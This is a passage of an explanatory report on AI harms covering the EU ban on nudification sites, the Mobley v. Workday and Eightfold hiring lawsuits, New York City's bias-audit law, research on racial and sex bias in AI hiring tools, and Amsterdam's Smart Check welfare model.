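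Children's own reports provide a partial check because they do not depend on where analysts search. The charity's Report Remove service lets under-18s ask for help with sexual images of themselves. By October 2026 it had received 420 reports from children who believed someone had faked or altered a picture to make it explicit, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of that increase may reflect more children knowing about the service. Still, both counts rose, and a child who makes such a report has usually discovered that a picture of them exists.

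### The first day of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the EU ban to a speed limit without cameras.

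One morning is too soon to judge enforcement, and an online site may be legal if it has a working consent check. Most of these sites seem to rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings. Mantzarlis and his co-author tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who did not exist. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

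This does not quite prove a breach, because the ban on intimate images protects only real, identifiable people. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process photographs or a legal safe harbour for tests with real pictures that people have donated. The second idea looks practical because an adult volunteer, unlike a child, can consent to the test. The tester can then upload her photograph without giving the site any evidence of that consent. If the site still produces a nude image of her, it has no reliable way to check for consent.

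Breaches are easier to find than to stop. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. An operator could block EU visitors and keep about five-sixths of its traffic, which would at least make the tools less convenient for teenagers there. An operator outside the EU could also ignore the fine.

Nudification sites depend on companies that cannot easily ignore European regulators. Mantzarlis found that they use services from Google and Cloudflare, and that the platform behind one of them had advertised on Meta. Shultz and colleagues want to place duties on app stores, payment firms, web hosts and the companies that register web addresses. They also want the ban to cover what they call gateway sites, which link to nudification tools but don't generate images themselves. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European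 Parliament and found 22 of them on gateway pages, where a link to a nudification tool appeared beside the politician's biography or portrait. Removing those pages would stop them from suggesting victims to users, although the tools would stay online.

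## The lawsuit over Workday's hiring software

Hiring software is harder for outsiders to test than a nudification site, where anyone can upload a picture and see the result. A job applicant who suspects that software marked her down for her age cannot easily apply again as a 30-year-old, and employers seldom explain a rejection. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in February 2023, was one of the first lawsuits to challenge the use of AI in hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

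Workday sells software that employers use to collect applications and manage staff. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say it handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

### Derek Mobley's rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so a reader could guess both his race and his age. By his account, Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

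A hundred rejections prove little on their own. On the plaintiffs' figures, employers made about one offer for every 13 applications. But someone with a 2% chance of an offer each time, perhaps because he applies for popular jobs, would have about a 13% chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. The night-time email suggests that a machine sent the rejection, but the machine could have been applying a fixed rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a particular licence.

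### A vendor as the employer's agent

US discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support his theories of liability, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, but she let him try again.

He did better in July, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Lin pointed out that the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor becomes an agent when employers hand over a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program does the rejecting.

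Lin used the example of a spreadsheet to show the limit of this liability. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because its software took no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally. If the vendor were not liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be.

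Mobley lost on three points. Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool disadvantages a group is not the same as intending that result. He can ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerges. She also dismissed a claim that Workday had helped employers break California's discrimination law, because he had not alleged that any particular employer discriminated against him, but she let him amend it.

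At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore did not establish that Workday's AI had scored Mobley, let alone that it had discriminated against him. It is also one trial judge's reading of the statutes, which other courts need not follow.

### The same error at many employers

Vendor liability matters more when many employers use the same tool. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five, for instance because it mishandles career breaks. If a woman applies to ten employers that each use a different tool with that error rate, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same tool and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is one in five. Applying to more employers that use the tool does not help her, and each employer sees only one unremarkable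 rejection.

Workday's software is less uniform than this, because it compares each CV with a particular job posting and employers choose their own settings. The risk probably lies between the two figures. Still, a successful suit against one employer would change hiring only at that employer, while an order against the vendor could correct the tool for every customer.

### Older applicants join the case

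In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together in a collective action. People have to opt into a collective action, whereas the court's decision in a class action typically covers everyone in the group who does not opt out.

*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020. They are included if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. They don't have to have been qualified for the job, because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could matter later, when the court considers who can claim damages.

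Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, so the notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. That summer she added applicants scored by HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024, to the case. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Employment Law Worldview, and more than 15,000 did.

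Lin decided only that these people had enough in common to be notified. She did not decide whether the AI worked the same way for all of them, whether it disadvantaged older people, or what counts as a recommendation. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, labels applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and the parties still had to settle which labels counted as a refusal to recommend.

### The rulings of 2026

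In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reports. Bussing plays down the order's importance in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, and the age claim was indeed already going ahead. But two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under this statute. If the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court, agreed with them, the 15,000 would lose their federal age claim whatever the software had done. Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately, but Lin refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

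On 22 June she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California, so applicants who live in other states may be able to rely on that law too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday can be held directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

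Lin also let Jill Hughes pursue a disability claim based on her asthma and history of surviving cancer. Hughes alleges that hiring software can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, but nobody has yet proved that Workday's software did so. Another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, lost a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because she had not asked permission to add it, so the court never considered its merits.

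On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions as well. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

### How a disparate-impact case works

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. The plaintiffs have to prove that it does, which takes several steps. In an invented example, 10,000 people over 40 and 10,000 younger people apply for similar jobs at companies that use the same matching tool. The tool rates 50% of the younger applicants "strong" or "good", but only 35% of the older ones.

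The plaintiffs first identify the practice that causes the harm. At trial, they would point to the matching tool, because "Workday's software" is probably too vague when much of it only stores forms.

Next they show the disparity and connect it to that practice. With 20,000 applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. But the gap could exist because older applicants applied for more senior jobs or listed fewer of the skills in the postings. An expert would therefore compare applicants with similar experience, or compare results at the same employers before and after they started using the tool.

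If the plaintiffs succeed, the defendant has to justify the practice. For race and sex claims, it must show that the scores are job-related and necessary to the business, for instance because people with higher scores later perform better at work. A vendor could find this hard to show, because it may never find out how its customers' new employees performed.

If it does, the plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, such as a version of the tool that ignores graduation dates and picks equally good employees while leaving a smaller gap between the groups.

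Age discrimination claims, like those of the 15,000 people in the collective, are harder to win than race or sex discrimination claims. The defendant only needs to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, such as current technical skills, and plaintiffs cannot defeat that defence just by pointing to a better alternative.

### What disclosure has and has not produced

An applicant on her own usually gets stuck at the second step. She knows she was rejected, but she doesn't know her score, anyone else's score, or whether the employer had switched the tool on. She can sue based on suspicious circumstances, as Mobley did, but she needs data on thousands of other people to win.

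Discovery can make Workday disclose some of this information. The court made Workday identify the customers that used HiredScore's AI features. Workday also confirmed that it can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agrees. In 2025 Lin expected the data problem to be manageable, since Workday stores the applications and its contracts let it access them under a court order. Graduation years could substitute for missing ages.

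A year later, on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler took a narrower view and ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. She found that the clause about court orders did not give Workday a legal right to obtain the data on demand. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed employers, some of which told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler urged everyone to work out a solution.

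Beeler also let Workday withhold the data from its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. She held that mentioning the tests outside the litigation did not waive the privilege. Workday still cites its testing in public. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, it said it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

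A reasonable argument for this rule is that a company that had to give every result to its opponents might not test at all. But the rule fails the second test of accountability, that somebody else can check the results. Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises companies, recommend that others also run their bias tests under lawyers' direction to keep the results privileged.

The plaintiffs won access to reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so these reports may show whether the company knew of possible disparities. They cannot show how the tools treated applicants at thousands of other employers.

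### Workday's defence

Workday denies discriminating. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare the qualifications in an application with those the employer wants, and that they are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". If true, this is a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination but a weak one to a claim of disparate impact, since a graduation date can stand in for age.

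Workday mainly argues that employers make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's November filings, in which it calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organizations use its software, and each decides whether to switch on the AI features and how to configure them. Besides Candidate Skills Match, the plaintiffs challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, so a court would have to examine each job separately.

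The strength of this argument depends on how recruiters use the scores. If a recruiter has 400 applications and opens only the 30 with the highest scores, the software has in effect rejected the other 370, even though a person formally rejects them. If she reads all 400 and ignores the scores, the software has not harmed anyone. Records of which applications recruiters opened, and in what order, would help show how much they relied on the scores.

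Workday also argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the collective. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says the plaintiffs' sworn statements cover 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not, and describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. This weakens any case built on individual stories, but it does not clear the software. Most applications fail anyway, so both groups would produce mostly rejections even if the AI had halved an older applicant's chances. Comparing success rates would be more informative.

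The age claim has the most obvious gap. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin has not ruled on these arguments. But unless the plaintiffs find applicants' ages or a good substitute before trial, they will struggle to show an age disparity.

### The suit against Eightfold

In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, on a theory that does not require them to prove discrimination. They argue that Eightfold's scores, which rate applicants' likely success from zero to five, are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the law that governs credit bureaus and background checks.

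If they are right, an employer must tell an applicant and get her written permission before obtaining such a report. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute any errors, and the company that compiled the report must generally investigate within 30 days.

| | *Mobley v. Workday* | The Eightfold suit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What an applicant must prove | The tool disadvantaged a protected group and affected her application | The score is a consumer report, and the company broke the rules for such reports |
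| What she would see before a rejection | Nothing | A notice, then a copy of the report |
| What could change | A court could order the vendor to fix the tool for everyone | She could have errors about herself corrected |
| Money | Under federal law, mainly lost pay; potentially more under California law | Her actual losses, or $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation |
| Harm it would miss | Mistakes that affect all groups equally | Accurate data that the tool uses in a discriminatory way |

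The case against Eightfold depends heavily on where the company gets its information. The plaintiffs allege that it gathers details about applicants from outside sources such as LinkedIn, which would make it resemble a background-check company. Eightfold says that it uses only data provided by candidates or its customers, and that it does not scrape social media. If so, it can argue that it merely helps employers analyse their own files, much like the spreadsheet in Lin's example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, said in 2024 guidance that such scores could be consumer reports, but withdrew the guidance in 2025.

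Even if applicants win, they might not get to see everything they want. The Act lets a reporting company leave risk scores and predictors out of the file it must show people on request, so an applicant might have to rely on the employer's duty to give her the report itself.

Mobley would gain little from the right to correct errors if a tool marked him down for graduating in 1995, because the date is accurate. An applicant whose report had the wrong job history could get it fixed within weeks, whatever her race or age. The Eightfold theory could also help discrimination claims indirectly. If thousands of applicants received their reports and shared them, along with their ages, with a researcher or law firm, outsiders could start to look for the disparity that Mobley's lawyers are still trying to measure.

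## Testing hiring tools for bias

New York City has tried to make employers publish figures on how their hiring software treats different groups. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an automated tool to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law applies to employers and employment agencies, not to the software vendors whose liability is at issue in *Mobley*.

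The audits compare people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They do not cover age or disability, so they would not have helped the older applicants who are suing Workday. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a bad result may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For example, if a tool passes 200 of 400 applicants in group A (50%) and 60 of 200 in group B (30%), group B's impact ratio is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6.

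Under the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool would deserve a closer look. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". As in a disparate-impact lawsuit, a gap alone does not prove discrimination.

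Small changes to the data can move the ratio a long way:

| Version of the invented audit | Group A passes | Group B passes | Group B's impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 200 of 400 | 60 of 200 | 0.60 |
| One-twentieth of the size | 10 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 |
| The same, but two more people in group B pass | 10 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 1.00 |
| 100 more applicants of unknown group, 50 of whom pass: worst case for B | 250 of 450 | 60 of 250 | 0.43 |
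| The same 100 applicants: best case for B | 200 of 450 | 110 of 250 | 0.99 |
| Original pooled with an employer that passes 500 of 1,000 in each group | 700 of 1,400 | 560 of 1,200 | 0.93 |

With 30 applicants, two decisions separate an alarming result from a perfect one. Auditors can check for this with a significance test, which divides the gap between the two pass rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance. For the original audit, in which 43.3% of all applicants passed, the calculation is

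z = (0.50 − 0.30) ÷ √(0.433 × 0.567 × (1/400 + 1/200)) = 4.7.

A score above 1.96 conventionally counts as significant. The small audit has the same ratio but scores only 1.0, so chance could easily explain the gap. The opposite can happen in a large audit. If 50% of 10,000 people in one group pass and 42% of 10,000 in another, the ratio of 0.84 meets the guideline, but chance would almost never produce that gap.

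Local Law 144 deals with small groups by letting auditors leave out any that make up less than 2% of the data. This often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

### Missing and pooled data

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 83% lacked this information for some applicants. Where an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, the researchers calculated how much that could change each ratio. In the worst case, where all of these applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this case is unlikely. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

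An employer may rely on an audit that pools results from many companies using the same tool, and pooling can hide a problem even when the data are complete. In the table, the first employer could publish a ratio of 0.93 even though its own is 0.6.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in real data. They obtained records of about four million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores people on how they play online games. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the 0.8 threshold commonly used to flag adverse impact. But 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black people went to these positions. The true extent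 could be greater, because only 40% of applicants had reported their race.

In the same records, 4% of people who applied to ten positions using one vendor's software were not recommended for any of them, a higher share than chance would produce.

For tools that give a score, the audit reports the share of each group that scored above the median, regardless of the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. The impact ratio is 0.85 at the median but about 0.66 if the employer interviews only the top 5%. The published figure would meet the guideline even though the employer's actual selections fell well short of it.

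Some audits did not use data from real applicants. The law allows employers to use test data if they have too little of their own. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used scores from a random number generator and so provided no information about the tool.

### How employers could decide that the law did not cover them

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

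Most of the other employers may not have broken the law, because employers judge for themselves whether it covers them. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that "substantially assist[s] or replace[s]" human discretion and excludes spreadsheets and calculators. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the quoted phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). An employer is covered only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

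Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties. A company that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the interview 35% needs an audit, but one that reverses those weights does not, even if it interviews only people with high scores. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

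When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue, whereas the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Such decisions may be why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8.

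Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This is compatible with the other finding, although it looks much worse, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8. Neither sample provides much information about the employers that published nothing.

### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

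The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. Even a working hotline would miss many violations, because an applicant who never gets a notice has no reason to suspect that the employer uses a hiring tool.

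The department disputed that non-compliance was widespread and cited limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations, including better reviews of published audits, but declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

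New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. It would be more useful to require employers to file each audit with the city and break down the results by position. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position.

### Résumés that differ only in the name

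An impact ratio reflects both a tool's behaviour and real differences between applicants. Researchers can isolate the behaviour by giving the tool the same résumé under different names.

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington published the best-known early test of this kind in 2024. They used three embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers, to rank more than 500 résumés by how closely they matched job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons and names associated with women in 11%. Cutting the résumés to a name and a job title increased biased outcomes by 22.2%, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. The name apparently mattered more when the models had less experience to compare.

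A year later, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found bias in the opposite direction. The researchers gave chatbot-style models real résumés from information technology, with names that signalled race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each prompt also told the model not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the models treated the groups almost equally.

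The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. The gap remained about as large when the researchers removed the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, an obvious possible cause.

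*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It used about 6,000 real job postings and 24,024 pairs of invented candidates with identical qualifications, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, invited white candidates 2.1 percentage points more often and men 1.9 points more often. For comparison, a large field experiment with human employers found a 1.6-point gap in favour of white applicants. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and most of those tested for sex bias favoured women.

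The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to remove bias first overcorrected and later became more precise. That is plausible, but the test included only one model from the older generation and predates the flagship models of autumn 2026. A bias in favour of a disadvantaged group is still unequal treatment, and a rejected white man could sue over it under the same federal law.

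### Why the results differ

The results of a bias test can depend heavily on the task given to the model. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs and found little or no bias based on names, including Indian surnames associated with caste. But when a model had to choose between two candidates, the order of the résumés significantly affected its choice. An applicant could lose because her résumé came second, and an audit by race and sex would not detect this.

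In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate salaries instead. They turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into versions for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups. All five models, most of them fairly old, gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini's gap was $899. Most recent models in Gao and colleagues' test preferred women for an interview, but models can still suggest paying women less.

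The male and female versions differed in more than the name. The men's versions used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. When the researchers used the same descriptions for both sexes, the name, title and pronouns accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. A study that changes only names would miss the rest of the gap.

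A model's bias affects a yes-or-no answer only when a candidate is near the cut-off. If a prompt leads the model to accept nearly everyone, a small bias changes few decisions. An instruction to accept only the top 10% puts different candidates near the cut-off and can reveal an existing bias. This may explain part of Karvonen and Marks's result, though not why adding a company description had such a large effect.

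The direction of the bias can also vary from one résumé to the next. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model scored an underqualified candidate lower when the résumé included a name, while another model scored a well-qualified candidate higher when it did. Employers therefore learn little from a vendor's claim that the underlying model is unbiased. They need to test the tool with their own prompt, job advert and cut-off, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

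### Whether human reviewers correct the software

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. In a survey cited in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organizations that used AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well human review guards against biased AI recommendations. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers controlled how biased the AI's recommendations were. People who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI was moderately biased towards either group, people favoured that group too. When it was severely biased, they picked the candidates it recommended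 about 90% of the time.

These reviewers had shown no overall racial preference before, but their choices reproduced the software's bias. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. A recruiter might resist more if the software rejected someone clearly better. But reviewers, like rejected applicants, cannot see a pattern in a single decision.

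Reading a model's explanation also does little to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which a model changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex was changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Roy and colleagues also found that the reasons models gave often did not match their decisions.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, are more optimistic about human oversight, which they conclude is important for reducing bias. Kaya works for Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company. Their study compared gender bias on a real recruitment platform when recruiters searched for candidates themselves, when AI matched candidates to jobs, and when the two were combined. The American study instead tested how people respond to an AI that is deliberately biased by race.

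Human review probably works better if recruiters rate applications before they see the software's scores, since people in the experiment chose evenly without AI. Under Local Law 144, however, an employer that claims to give its recruiters' judgement more weight than the score may escape the audit, even if the recruiters nearly always follow the score.

### Ways to reduce the bias

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
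| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing names | The résumé | Other details still signal race or sex |
| Instructions not to discriminate | The prompt | They can fail when the prompt becomes more realistic |
| Internal editing | The model's calculations | It requires access to the model's internals |
| Adjusted thresholds | The score needed to pass | Different thresholds by race or sex are generally illegal in the United States |

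Removing names from résumés is easy and worth doing, but it leaves plenty of other clues to an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks took the names off some résumés and added membership of a college alumni network. The models favoured people linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The pymetrics software used game results instead of résumés and still produced racial disparities for many positions.

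Instructions are just as easy to use but less reliable. Karvonen and Marks tested four, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. On average, these kept the gap near zero in the simple task but not in the realistic one. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap for one company's prompt, but it returned when the researchers told the models to be highly selective.

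Their own remedy was to edit the model's internal representations. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks gave models texts about people of different races, averaged the activations for each group, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They found a direction for sex in the same way. Then, while the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along each direction:

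v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, v·u measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint. If texts about white people averaged 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people averaged 1, the edit would set every résumé's value along that direction to 2 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

The edit usually reduced the gap to under one percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked when a college was the only clue to a candidate's demographic group, although the researchers had derived the directions from different texts. The edited models scored 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points lower on a general knowledge test, depending on the model. The researchers tried the edit only on four models with published weights, for Black and white candidates and for men and women. An employer that rents a commercial model cannot make such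 an edit itself, though the developer could. The edit may not work as well for age or disability, which may affect a résumé in many more ways.

Adjusting cut-offs directly changes the impact ratio. In the invented audit, lowering group B's cut-off so that 20 more people pass would raise its ratio from 0.6 to 0.8. But the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests, and a court could well treat a résumé score as such a test. Equal pass rates can also conflict with other definitions of fairness, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair welfare model.

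However, an employer may lower the cut-off for everybody. In the bell-curve example, selecting the top half instead of the top 5% raises the ratio from 0.66 to 0.85. Recruiters then have to read ten times as many applications, although the employer bought the software to avoid that work.

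## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam tested its own software much more thoroughly than New York requires employers to test theirs. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city measured bias in both the model and its caseworkers, consulted welfare recipients and gave journalists the code. It still stopped the project in November 2023 because it could not rule out discrimination. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the case with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

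Dutch officials had good reason to be careful because the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of childcare benefit claimants, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. Officials demanded the benefits back, often tens of thousands of euros per family. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. By the end of 2025, the state had paid more than €1.7 billion in compensation, according to government answers to the Dutch Senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026).

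From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients for fraud risk and investigated those with the highest scores (*rotterdam risk score*). Journalists later obtained the model and tested it on invented people. According to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), a young mother from abroad who was short of money and spoke little Dutch had one of the highest-risk profiles. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

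### How the city built the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, but they can still delay money the applicant needs.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial review of applications. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection, since recipients must repay benefits they were not entitled to. A flag did not itself reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application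 really needed investigation, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the caseworkers' prejudices along with their expertise. If caseworkers had wrongly faulted one ethnic group more often, the records would show that group making more errors. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

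The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which scores each characteristic largely separately and adds up the results, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. The city flagged anyone who scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

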